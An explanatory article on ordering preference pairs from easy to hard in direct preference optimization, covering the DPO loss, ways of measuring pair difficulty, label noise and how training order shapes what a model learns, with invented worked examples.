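# Ordering preference pairs from easy to hard in direct preference optimization

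## What are preference pairs, and what does it mean to train on the easy ones first?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model, after its main training, towards answers that people prefer. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a longer procedure in which developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

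Developers normally train on preference pairs in random order, although the gap in quality between the two answers varies a lot from pair to pair. Some pairs contain an excellent answer and a useless one. In others, the answers are so close that a careful reader would hesitate to choose. In *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) proposed training on the clear cases first and the close calls last, and believed they were the first to use such an ordering in DPO. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the order matters and whether the close calls belong in the training data at all.

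### From four rated answers to preference pairs

Many of the experiments use the UltraFeedback dataset. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*UltraFeedback*, 2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and, for each prompt, randomly chose four language models from a pool of 17 to answer it. OpenAI's GPT-4 then read the four answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

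Suppose that the average scores for one prompt come out at 4.5, 4.0, 3.0 and 1.5 (invented numbers), and call the answers R1 to R4 from best to worst. Four answers make six possible pairs, and in each the higher-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. Pattnaik and colleagues kept three of the six, those with R1 as the chosen answer. The difference between the two scores in a pair is its reward gap. Here R1 against R4 has a gap of 3.0, R1 against R3 a gap of 1.5, and R1 against R2 a gap of only 0.5. (They also tried all six pairs and saw very little gain for the extra computation.)

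In this scheme, the pair with the widest gap between the judge's scores counts as easy and the pair with the narrowest gap counts as hard. The reasoning is that a model should more easily learn what separates a good answer from a bad one than what separates two good ones. That is plausible, but it is a guess, since it uses the judge's scores to predict what the model will find easy.

### The DPO loss

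A loss is a number that training tries to make small. The DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues defined is easiest to read in three steps, a ratio $\rho$, a margin $m$ and the loss itself:

$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$$m=\beta\,\bigl(\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log\sigma(m)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "win" and "lose"). $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen model against which DPO measures change. The reference is usually the model before preference training, and in that case $\rho(y)$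 is the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The implicit margin of the pair, $m$, is $\beta$ times how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The margin can be positive even if the chosen answer is still unlikely, or less likely than the rejected one. It can also grow while both answers become less probable, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one falls more.

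The formula follows from a short derivation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the model that earns the highest reward $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. Mathematicians can write down the best possible model under this objective, $\pi_r$, exactly. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$, a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

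$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another as $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction, leaving the implicit margin. Minimizing the DPO loss therefore makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, with the language model itself used as the reward model.

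Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are normally identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta=0.1$ the margin rises to about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. With $\beta=0.01$, the margin rises only to about 0.014 and the loss falls to 0.686. So the smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model can move from the reference before the loss flattens out.

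### The reward gap and the implicit margin

The reward gap and the implicit margin both measure how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one, so they are easy to confuse. The reward gap comes from an outside judge, which can be a person, a language model or a reward model. Researchers compute it before training, and it stays the same whichever model they train. The implicit margin comes from the model in training. It starts at zero for every pair, changes with every update, and depends on $\beta$ and the reference model.

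The DPO loss depends on which answer the judge preferred, but not on the size of the reward gap. In the invented example, GPT-4 scores R4 three points below R1 and R2 half a point below R1, yet both pairs start training with the same loss of 0.693. Sorting pairs by reward gap is one way to use that information in training.

A pair's reward gap does not always match how hard the pair is for a particular model to learn. A judge may score two answers far apart because one states a fact correctly, but a model that never learned the fact may struggle to raise the probability of that answer for the right reason. Or the judge may score the answers almost equally, while the chosen one has a trait, such as greater length, that the model picks up quickly. Several later studies therefore measure difficulty using the model.

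### Where the idea of a curriculum comes from

Presenting examples in order of difficulty goes by the name of curriculum learning. The name comes from Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, who traced the idea back at least to Jeffrey Elman's work of 1993 on teaching a simple grammar to a neural network. They defined a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions

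$$Q_\lambda(z)\propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

where $z$ is an example, $P(z)$ is the full distribution that the learner should eventually master, and $W_\lambda(z)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. As $\lambda$ climbs from 0 to 1, two things must hold. The variety of the examples (formally, the entropy of the distribution) has to increase, and the weight of an example may never go down. At the end every weight is 1 and the learner trains on everything.

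Under the original 2009 definition, a curriculum keeps the easy examples as it adds harder ones. The DPO schedule of Pattnaik and colleagues doesn't meet this definition, because it trains on the easy R1–R4 pairs, then replaces them with the R1–R3 pairs, and then replaces those with the hardest pairs, R1–R2.

In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a small network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The easy training set held only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network did best when it spent the first 128 of up to 256 passes on the easy set before switching to the full range of shapes. To test whether the gain came only from seeing more images, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together, and it did significantly worse than the network with the curriculum. A second experiment trained a language model on five-word windows from Wikipedia.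 Training began with windows containing only the 5,000 most common words, and each pass added 5,000 words until the vocabulary reached 20,000. The score, the average logarithm of the rank that the model gave to the correct next word (lower is better), was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without, a statistically significant but small difference.

The founding paper on curriculum learning reported gains from two different interventions: putting hard examples late and leaving them out. Its simplest experiment involved no ordering. It compared a linear classifier trained on all the points in two overlapping clouds with one trained only on the points that fell on the correct side of the ideal boundary. Leaving out the misleading points cut the error from 17.1% to 16.3%.

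### What order did for image classifiers

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, ran the largest of these tests of ordering, with more than 25,000 image classifiers. They ranked training images by how reliably other networks classified them without having trained on them. They then grew the training set on one of 180 schedules, adding images easy first, hard first, or in random order. Comparing against the random order separates the effect of difficulty from the effect of a growing dataset.

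On the standard benchmarks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ordinary training times, the order of examples made no detectable difference. On CIFAR-10, random order even had the best average accuracy. Many schedules beat the average of 540 ordinary training runs, but the best of 180 schedules could do so by chance. For a fairer comparison, Wu and colleagues divided the ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and took the best group. No schedule did significantly better than that group.

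Easy-first order did help when training was short or labels were wrong. At 1,760 and 352 steps, or roughly five passes and one pass over the data, it beat both ordinary training and hard-first order, and its advantage grew as training got shorter. When Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100, easy-first order won by a wide margin at every noise level. At 20% and 60% noise, though, training under the best schedules ended before reaching the scrambled images, so the gain in those runs came from leaving out bad data.

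DPO resembles both of the favourable situations. Training runs are short, with Pattnaik and colleagues training for three passes and Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, for one. The labels are also imperfect, and Gao and colleagues cite earlier findings of mislabelled pairs in the widely used version of UltraFeedback. This suggests that easy-first training would help DPO somewhat, and that part of any gain may come from seeing less of the hard material. However, Wu and colleagues warned against applying their results to dissimilar tasks, and choosing between two decent essays does not have a correct answer in the way that labelling a photograph of a dog does.

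### The data and the tests

Many studies use a "binarized" version of UltraFeedback, which has a single pair per prompt. Two other datasets also recur. Volunteers wrote and rated the conversations in OpenAssistant, so its reward gaps come from human ratings. The other, dpo-mix-7k, is from Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools. It is a mixture of about 7,000 pairs that Gao and colleagues describe as small but high-quality.

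Most of the results come from three tests, all judged by language models. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight fields, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, each answered by the tested model and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers, and the score is the win rate, the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Arena-Hard works similarly, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge but an older GPT-4 as the opponent.

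These judges are biased toward long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself, which gives a win rate of 50% by construction. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%, and asking it to be detailed raised it to 64.3%. To correct for length, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, how the two answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero and recomputed the win rate. With the same prompts, this length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

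The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This supports the ordering of 38 quite different models, but it is weaker evidence for a difference of two or three points between two training runs of the same model. Length also still affects the corrected win rate. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

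A further problem is that a model trained on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and then judged by GPT-4 may score higher partly because it has learned to produce the kind of responses GPT-4 rates highly.

### Late, never or most of all

Pattnaik and colleagues train on the hard pairs last because they think a model can use fine distinctions once it has learned coarse ones. Gao and colleagues instead discard the hardest half of the pairs in their UltraFeedback experiments. They argue that such pairs are too hard for a model of a given size to learn and harm training wherever they appear in the order.

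Other researchers hold that the hardest pairs are the most useful and seek them out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that difficult examples could in principle be more informative than easy ones. A model that can already tell good answers from bad may learn little from an easy pair. Researchers also define "hard" differently. Pattnaik and colleagues mostly use the judge's scores, while Gao and colleagues use the loss of models that never trained on the pair. As a result, one group may discard a pair that another would show first.

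## How is the difficulty of a pair measured?

Researchers have sorted preference pairs by at least seven measures of difficulty, all of which concern how hard the two answers are to tell apart. Three rely on an outside judge's opinion of the answers, and four on the probabilities a language model gives them. Some schedules are also based on how demanding the prompt is.

### Scores from a judge

The rating gap needs no extra computing because it is the reward gap calculated from the ratings that come with the dataset. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) preferred this measure for that reason in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*.

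The ratings are coarse, though. Pang and colleagues report that about half the pairs in both UltraFeedback and Argilla's mixture have a gap below 1.0, but their counts for UltraFeedback are 18,653 pairs below 1.0 and 30,653 below 1.5, out of about 61,000. If the gaps come in half-point steps, half the pairs have a gap of 1.0 or less. Some 30,000 pairs would then share two or three values, and sorting by rating gap would leave pairs with the same value in arbitrary order.

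Ratings are also poorly calibrated. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotators who agree on which answer is better may still score the two answers inconsistently. The paper instead proposes showing an annotator two preference pairs and asking which has the clearer winner. This orders pairs by difficulty without a rating scale, but it requires additional comparisons.

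A reward model can take the place of the ratings:

$$\Delta r=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

Reward model scores are continuous, so ties are rare, and scoring takes one pass through the model for each answer. But the scores vary between reward models. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs chosen because a strong reward model gave them the widest score gap among several answers to the same prompt. Some of these pairs were ambiguous under a second reward model with similar results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

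The gap is negative when the reward model scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), the rejected answer scores at least as high as the chosen one in 20–30% of the pairs in popular datasets. Sorting by this gap would treat these pairs as the hardest. Many of them may be mislabeled, but the reward model can also be wrong.

Rank distance uses only the order of the answers to a prompt. If $k$ is an answer's position, counted from the best, the distance is

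$$d=k_l-k_w$$

so R1 against R4 has a distance of 3 and R1 against R2 a distance of 1. It costs nothing once the ranking exists, and it avoids the calibration problem. Pattnaik and colleagues in effect sort by rank distance when they use GPT-4's scores, because within one prompt the R1–R4 pair always has the widest gap.

Rank distance and score gap can conflict when pairs come from different prompts. Suppose the answers to one prompt score 4.5, 4.4, 4.3 and 4.2, and the two best answers to another score 4.5 and 2.0. The R1–R4 pair of the first prompt has a gap of only 0.3, while the R1–R2 pair of the second has a gap of 2.5. Rank distance still puts the first pair in the easy group and the second in the hard group.

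### Scores from a language model's probabilities

A judge's scores describe the answers and ignore the model that will train on them. Pattnaik and colleagues therefore also tried the log-probability gap under the reference model:

$$\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

This takes one forward pass per answer, in which the model processes the answer once without training on it. Under this measure, the easiest of a prompt's three pairs is not necessarily R1 against R4.

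One weakness of using the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers is that it depends on their lengths. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (words and word fragments), and each token adds a negative number. If the average is −1 per token, a chosen answer of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200 have a gap of −100, whatever their quality. The gap is also measured on the model before any preference training. DPO's loss depends only on changes from that starting point, so the gap has no effect on a pair's starting loss.

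The implicit margin solves the second problem but needs a model that has already had preference training, $\pi_{\text{al}}$ (for "aligned"). It is the margin $m$ from the DPO loss, with $\pi_{\text{al}}$ in place of $\pi_\theta$. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before preference training.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used a published Llama 3 model as $\pi_{\text{al}}$ and used its scores to choose training data for other models. They didn't need to train a scoring model, so scoring each pair took only four forward passes. On Skywork, a dataset of 77,000 pairs, scoring every pair and then training on a selected tenth took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset.

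The ranking uses the signed value of the margin. A pair with a margin of −2 therefore counts as harder than one with a margin of 0, even though the aligned model clearly favors the rejected response in the first pair and neither response in the second.

The ranking might depend on the aligned model that produces it. Qi and colleagues repeated the selection with models from the Gemma 2 and Tulu 3 families and trained a reward model on each selected tenth. The three reward models scored between 74.9% and 75.9% on RewardBench, and Qi and colleagues conclude that pairs difficult for one model are generally difficult for all. This is indirect evidence, because different selections of data can train equally good reward models. Deng and colleagues compared the margins directly. They trained two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on a small random sample of the data and found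 a strong correlation between their implicit margins, although both models come from the same family.

Length matters here too, because the margin is also a sum over tokens. The chosen answers in Qi and colleagues' selection averaged 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 in the whole dataset. Dividing the margin by length produced a reward model that scored 74.2% instead of 75.9%.

### How late a model learns a pair

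Gao and colleagues define difficulty by the moment at which a model learns a pair. The learned step is

$$\text{LS}=\min\{\,t_0 : m_t>\delta\ \text{ for all } t>t_0\,\}$$

where $m_t$ is the pair's implicit margin after $t$ training steps. With the threshold $\delta=0.4$, this is the step after which the margin stays above 0.4 for good. Gao and colleagues compute it only for pairs outside the training data, so the order in which the model meets its training pairs does not decide the result.

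The meaning of a 0.4 margin depends on $\beta$, which was set to 0.01. Dividing 0.4 by 0.01 gives 40, so training must have raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 40 more than that of the rejected one. This multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{40}$, more than $10^{17}$, but the change is spread over many tokens. Two answers of 200 tokens each reach the threshold if training makes every token of the chosen answer about 10% more probable and every token of the rejected one about 10% less probable. Two answers of 40 tokens each would need changes five times as large in log-probability per token, so long answers reach the threshold more easily.

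At a margin of 0.4, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to about 0.513, and the probability that the model, used as a reward model, assigns to the recorded choice has risen from 50% to 60%. "Learned" therefore means that the model has a lasting but modest preference for the chosen answer. The formula cannot distinguish between pairs that never reach this margin.

The main drawback is the cost, because someone has to compute the margin of every pair after every update. Gao and colleagues therefore use validation loss as a cheaper substitute:

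$$\text{VL}=-\log\sigma(\hat m)$$

Here $\hat m$ is the pair's implicit margin under a scoring model trained on other pairs with ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues split the dataset at random into two halves, train a scoring model on each, and use each model to score the half it was not trained on. They do this three times, which gives six scoring models and three losses for each pair, and average the three losses.

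Estimates of the computing time vary. Gao and colleagues report about 8 GPU hours for their whole method with a 7-billion-parameter model, or one hour on eight GPUs. Pang and colleagues report 20 minutes on eight GPUs for computing the losses, and 40 minutes for training once on all of UltraFeedback. The 20 minutes probably exclude training the scoring models, since that takes six runs on half the data, equivalent to three full runs or about two hours.

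Validation loss also depends on the rest of the dataset, because the models that score a pair were trained on the other half of the pairs. If longer answers are usually preferred in that half, a pair in which the shorter answer is rightly preferred will get a high loss, even if people find the choice obvious.

### How stable the ranking is

To test whether difficulty is a lasting property of a pair, Gao and colleagues followed 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback through 40 training runs. They trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each on ten different subsets of the data. The pairs' learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and their order stayed much the same when the model, data and random seed changed.

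They then compared this order with the one from validation loss. After averaging over the runs, the rank correlation between learned step and validation loss was between 0.92 and 0.93 for all four models. Both measures also put mostly the same pairs in the harder half.

This is good evidence that validation loss can replace the learned step, but weaker evidence that either measures difficulty in a broader sense. Both are derived from the implicit margin of a DPO-trained model on pairs it has not trained on, so a trait that distorts one, such as length, is likely to distort the other. All 40 runs also drew their training data from the same dataset, so they shared its peculiarities.

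### Three pairs in three different orders

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a dataset contains these three pairs:

- **Pair A** asks for the date of a treaty. The chosen answer has the right date and the rejected answer the wrong one.
- **Pair B** asks for an explanation of tides. Both answers are good, but the chosen one is longer and uses bullet points.
- **Pair C** asks for a polite email to a landlord. The rejected answer is rude.

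GPT-4 rates the answers, a large aligned model supplies the implicit margin, and small scoring models supply the validation loss.

| | Rating gap | Margin under the aligned model | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A (treaty) | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Pair B (tides) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Pair C (email) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Order, easiest first | A, C, B | C, A, B | B, C, A |

GPT-4 rates the answer with the wrong date much lower, so pair A has the widest rating gap. The small scoring models never learned the date, so their margin on pair A stays at zero and their loss at 0.69. But they learned from the rest of the data that long answers with bullet points are usually preferred, which makes pair B easy for them. The aligned model was trained on preference data that did not reward length, and it hardly distinguishes the two explanations of tides in pair B.

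A researcher who wants to drop the hardest of the three pairs would therefore drop pair B if they measure difficulty by the rating gap or the aligned model's margin, but pair A if they measure it by validation loss.

### Does the reward gap predict validation loss?

Two groups have directly compared the reward gap with validation loss, and their reports conflict. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss, then measured the reward gap in each group, once with GPT-4's ratings and once with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The difficult pairs tended to have larger negative gaps and longer answers, but the three groups overlapped so much that they considered neither the reward gap nor length a reliable sign of difficulty. They also cite the overlap as evidence that the trends are not statistically significant. Overlap cannot establish that, because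 in a large dataset a small difference between averages can be significant even if the groups overlap almost completely. The overlap does show that the reward gap is a poor predictor of any single pair's validation loss.

Pang and colleagues used the validation losses that Gao and colleagues had computed with three models. They reported a "clear positive correlation" between rating gap and validation loss, without giving a coefficient, and took it as support for using the rating gap as an easier-to-obtain substitute for validation loss. But a wide gap and a low loss are both supposed to indicate an easy pair, so the correlation would be negative if the two measures agreed. Either the description has the direction reversed, or the pairs that GPT-4 separates more clearly tend to have higher loss. Pang and colleagues also tried the distance between the two answers' embeddings (lists of numbers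 that represent the meaning of a text) and were surprised to find that pairs with a wider rating gap tended to have answers closer in meaning.

A third comparison is indirect but easier to interpret. For any one scoring model, validation loss falls steadily as the implicit margin rises, so the two measures rank pairs in opposite orders. Deng and colleagues plotted the implicit margins of UltraFeedback pairs against the gaps from an external reward model and found a weak correlation. Pairs with a high implicit margin had external gaps of every size, including strongly negative ones. Together with Gao and colleagues' result, this suggests that sorting by reward gap and sorting by validation loss produce substantially different curricula, so a finding about "hard pairs" under one measure may not hold under the other.

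### Three causes of a high validation loss

A pair can have a high validation loss because the answers are nearly tied, because the label is wrong, or because the model cannot learn the distinction. The Bradley–Terry model lets us compare these causes. It assumes that a judge prefers the better answer with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' rewards. A judge would therefore pick the weaker answer about 45% of the time when $\Delta = 0.2$ and about 12% of the time when $\Delta = 2$.

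These differences are on the model's own scale, so a 2-point rating gap from GPT-4 doesn't imply 88% agreement. The gaps from a trained reward model fit the formula more closely. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites a 2022 finding that the accuracy of reward models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters roughly follows it.

Suppose that a scoring model has learned the judges' preferences perfectly, so that its implicit margin equals $\Delta$. On a near-tie with $\Delta=0.2$, its loss is 0.60 if the dataset recorded the majority's choice and 0.80 if it recorded the minority's. The average over many such pairs is 0.69, practically the same as before training, and no model can achieve a lower average. On a clear pair with $\Delta=2$, the loss is 0.13 if the label is right and 2.13 if it is reversed. If the model has instead failed to learn what separates the answers in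 a clear pair, its margin stays at zero and its loss at 0.69.

| Pair | Margin of the scoring model | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, right label, learned | 2 | 0.13 |
| Near-tie, learned | 0.2 or −0.2 | 0.60 or 0.80 |
| Clear, right label, not learned | 0 | 0.69 |
| Clear, wrong label | −2 | 2.13 |

A pair whose answers are about equally good and a pair the model hasn't yet learned to rank have almost the same loss, although a better model could lower the loss only on the second. A very high loss suggests that the label is wrong but doesn't prove it. For example, a model that has learned to favour long answers can have a strongly negative margin, and therefore a high loss, on a correctly labelled pair in which the short answer is better.

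The reward gap is more useful for judging whether a label is reliable. Deng and colleagues treat each label as the result of the true reward difference plus a random error. Reversing a label takes a larger error when the true difference is wider, so wrong labels should be concentrated among pairs with narrow gaps.

Gao and colleagues attribute a high validation loss mostly to the limits of the model. To test whether wrong labels could explain it instead, they reversed the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest validation loss in Argilla's mixture. The performance of a Mistral model still dropped when training reached those pairs, which makes it unlikely that most of them had wrong labels. However, a third of them still could, because reversing every label spoils the right ones while correcting the wrong ones, so one would expect a benefit only if more than about half were wrong.

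In another experiment, on UltraFeedback, they corrected only the labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 19.1% for a Llama 3 model. These small gains also suggest that wrong labels are not the main problem, assuming ArmoRM can find them.

Gao and colleagues' examples from Argilla's mixture show at least two of the three causes. In the three pairs with the lowest validation loss, the rejected answers respond to plain requests, such as putting spaces between words, with text full of giggling and bouncing. Pairs around the 60% mark are correctly labelled but require particular skills, such as adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one or translating from Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues consider two of the three pairs with the highest loss mislabelled. One of these asks whether a sentence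 about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a text. The rejected answer is "Yes.", and the chosen one is a long, excited monologue much like the rejected answers in the easiest pairs. A scoring model that had correctly learned to avoid that style would have a high loss on this pair because the label is wrong.

Nine pairs are too few to estimate how common each cause is. Agreement between the 40 training runs does not help either, because wrong labels and near-ties are the same for every model.

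## Why could the order of pairs change what the model learns?

The DPO loss is an average over all the pairs, so it does not depend on their order. If training always reached the lowest possible loss, the order could at most affect which of several equally good solutions the model ended up with. In practice, training stops long before that, after one to three passes over the data, and each update depends on how the earlier ones changed the model. The order could therefore affect what the model learns, but we can't infer from this which order is best.

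### A weight and a direction

For a single pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit margin. The slope of this function is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin depends on the parameters $\theta$ only through the trained model's probabilities for the two answers, because the reference model stays fixed. The chain rule then gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues used to explain a DPO update:

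$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\;\underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{direction}}$$

Training moves the parameters a small step against this gradient. The direction is the change in the parameters that most quickly raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The weight, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pair moves the parameters in that direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out the weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

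Every margin starts at 0, so every pair starts with a weight of exactly one half, however far apart a judge scored its two answers. This reward gap appears in neither the loss nor the gradient. At the start, pairs differ only in the direction of their gradients, which depends on the texts of the answers. Sorting by reward gap therefore affects training only by changing which directions the model follows early and which it follows late.

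The weights separate once the margins do.

| Implicit margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Once the model has learned a pair well, the pair's gradient becomes small. This effect, called saturation, follows directly from the formula. *PairIT* (2026), a paper on designing molecules, proves that a pair's gradient shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-m}$ as the margin $m$ grows, provided the gradients of the log-probabilities stay bounded. It then assumes that the margin grows in proportion to the outside gap, in which case the pairs with the widest gaps would saturate first. The weak correlation that Deng and colleagues found between implicit margins and a reward model's gaps suggests that this assumption holds loosely at best for UltraFeedback.

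How soon saturation sets in depends on $\beta$. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 20 more than that of the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 2 and the weight has fallen to 0.12. With $\beta=0.01$, the value Gao and colleagues used, the margin is 0.2 and the weight is still 0.45. A pair that reaches a margin of 0.4, their threshold for counting it as learned, still has four fifths of its original weight. Saturation probably has little effect in runs like theirs unless the margins grow far beyond that threshold.

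Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, further weakens the down-weighting of saturated pairs when pairs are sorted. It divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. In a shuffled batch, saturated pairs have less influence than the others because their weights are smaller. When a sorted schedule fills whole batches with saturated pairs, all the weights shrink together, and Adam partly scales the step back up.

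### An easy-first run and a hard-first run

An invented example shows how the weights affect training under each order. It has one group of easy pairs and one group of hard pairs, and all the pairs in a group behave alike. A step on the easy group raises the easy margin by the full weight, and a step on the hard group raises the hard margin by half the weight. Each step also moves the other group's margin by a quarter of the weight, up if the two groups call for similar changes to the model and down if they conflict. Each run has eight steps on one group and then eight on the other.

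In the easy-first run, the weight of the easy pairs falls from 0.50 to 0.13 over the eight steps, and their margin reaches 2.05. These steps also change the margin of the hard pairs, before any training on them. If the groups agree, the hard margin rises to 0.51, so the hard pairs start training with a weight of 0.37. If the groups conflict, it falls to −0.51, and they start with a weight of 0.63.

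In the hard-first run, the weight of the hard pairs falls more slowly, from 0.50 to 0.22, and their margin reaches only 1.35. The easy pairs then start with a weight of 0.34 if the groups agree and 0.66 if they conflict.

| | Final easy margin | Final hard margin |
|---|---|---|
| Groups agree, easy first | 2.57 | 1.57 |
| Groups agree, hard first | 2.21 | 1.74 |
| Groups conflict, easy first | 1.21 | 1.16 |
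| Groups conflict, hard first | 1.91 | 0.71 |

When the groups agree, each group does somewhat better if it goes first, because the model trains on it at full weight and the later training on the other group also helps it. When they conflict, each group does better if it goes last, because the later steps undo part of the earlier ones. In either case, neither order gives both groups a wider margin than the other order would, so the weights alone are not a reason to start with the easy pairs.

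The example fixes the overlap between the groups in advance, but in a real network the directions change as the model changes. If training on easy pairs changed the model so that hard pairs then moved it in a more useful direction, easy-first order would have an advantage that this arithmetic cannot show. Advocates of curricula care most about this effect.

DPO on shuffled pairs already works somewhat like a curriculum. As the model learns what separates good answers from bad ones, the margins of easy pairs widen, even for pairs it hasn't trained on yet. This lowers their weights, so hard pairs make up a growing share of each update. Explicitly ordering the pairs from easy to hard makes this shift stronger.

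Some curricula also change the weights by replacing the reference model with a copy of the current model during training. This resets every margin to 0 and every weight to one half, so saturated pairs, whose weights had fallen close to 0, contribute substantially to the gradient again. Any gain from such a curriculum may come from the reset rather than the order.

### Which preferences a model learns first

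In a shuffled run, a model learns some preferences much sooner than others. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, offered a theory of which ones it learns sooner. They used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that has 500 statements that fit and 500 that don't for each of many personality traits and beliefs. The prompt asks the model whether it would say a statement, and the chosen answer is "Yes" if the statement fits the trait and "No" if it doesn't. Im and Li trained only the last layer of a Llama 2 model, which converts the model's internal representation of a text into word probabilities.

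They call a trait distinguishable if the average representation of the statements that fit it lies far from the average representation of those that don't. Their main theorem limits how far the last layer's weights $W$ can move in $t$ steps:

$$\lVert W(t)-W(0)\rVert\le 6\,\beta'\,\eta\,t\,d^{\,\Delta-1/2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ the number of dimensions of the representation, $\beta'=\beta\sqrt{d}$, and $d^{\Delta}$ the distance between the two averages. This is an upper bound, so it allows faster learning of distinguishable traits but doesn't guarantee it. A second theorem guarantees a minimum rate of improvement proportional to the distance, but only if the statements in each group lie close together. Measurements across five traits agreed with the theory, with the loss falling and the weights moving faster for the more distinguishable traits.

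The equal weights at the start help explain how a model learns several traits at once. Let $b_i$ be the difference between the two averages for trait $i$. Since every example starts with a weight of one half, the first update is proportional to the plain average $\bar b$ of all the $b_i$, and the gain for trait $i$ is proportional to $\bar b\cdot b_i$. A trait with a long $b_i$ contributes more to the shared update and also gains more from it. When Im and Li trained a model on two traits together, the loss fell faster on the trait with the larger predicted gain, and the difference was larger when the predicted gains were further apart.

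This result gives little support to easy-first training. Every pair in the experiment has the same two answers, so distinguishability depends on the prompts and doesn't measure a judge's reward gap. Im and Li also never varied the order. They worry that DPO will neglect preferences that are important but hard to distinguish, and putting the distinguishable ones first would make the model learn those even earlier relative to the rest.

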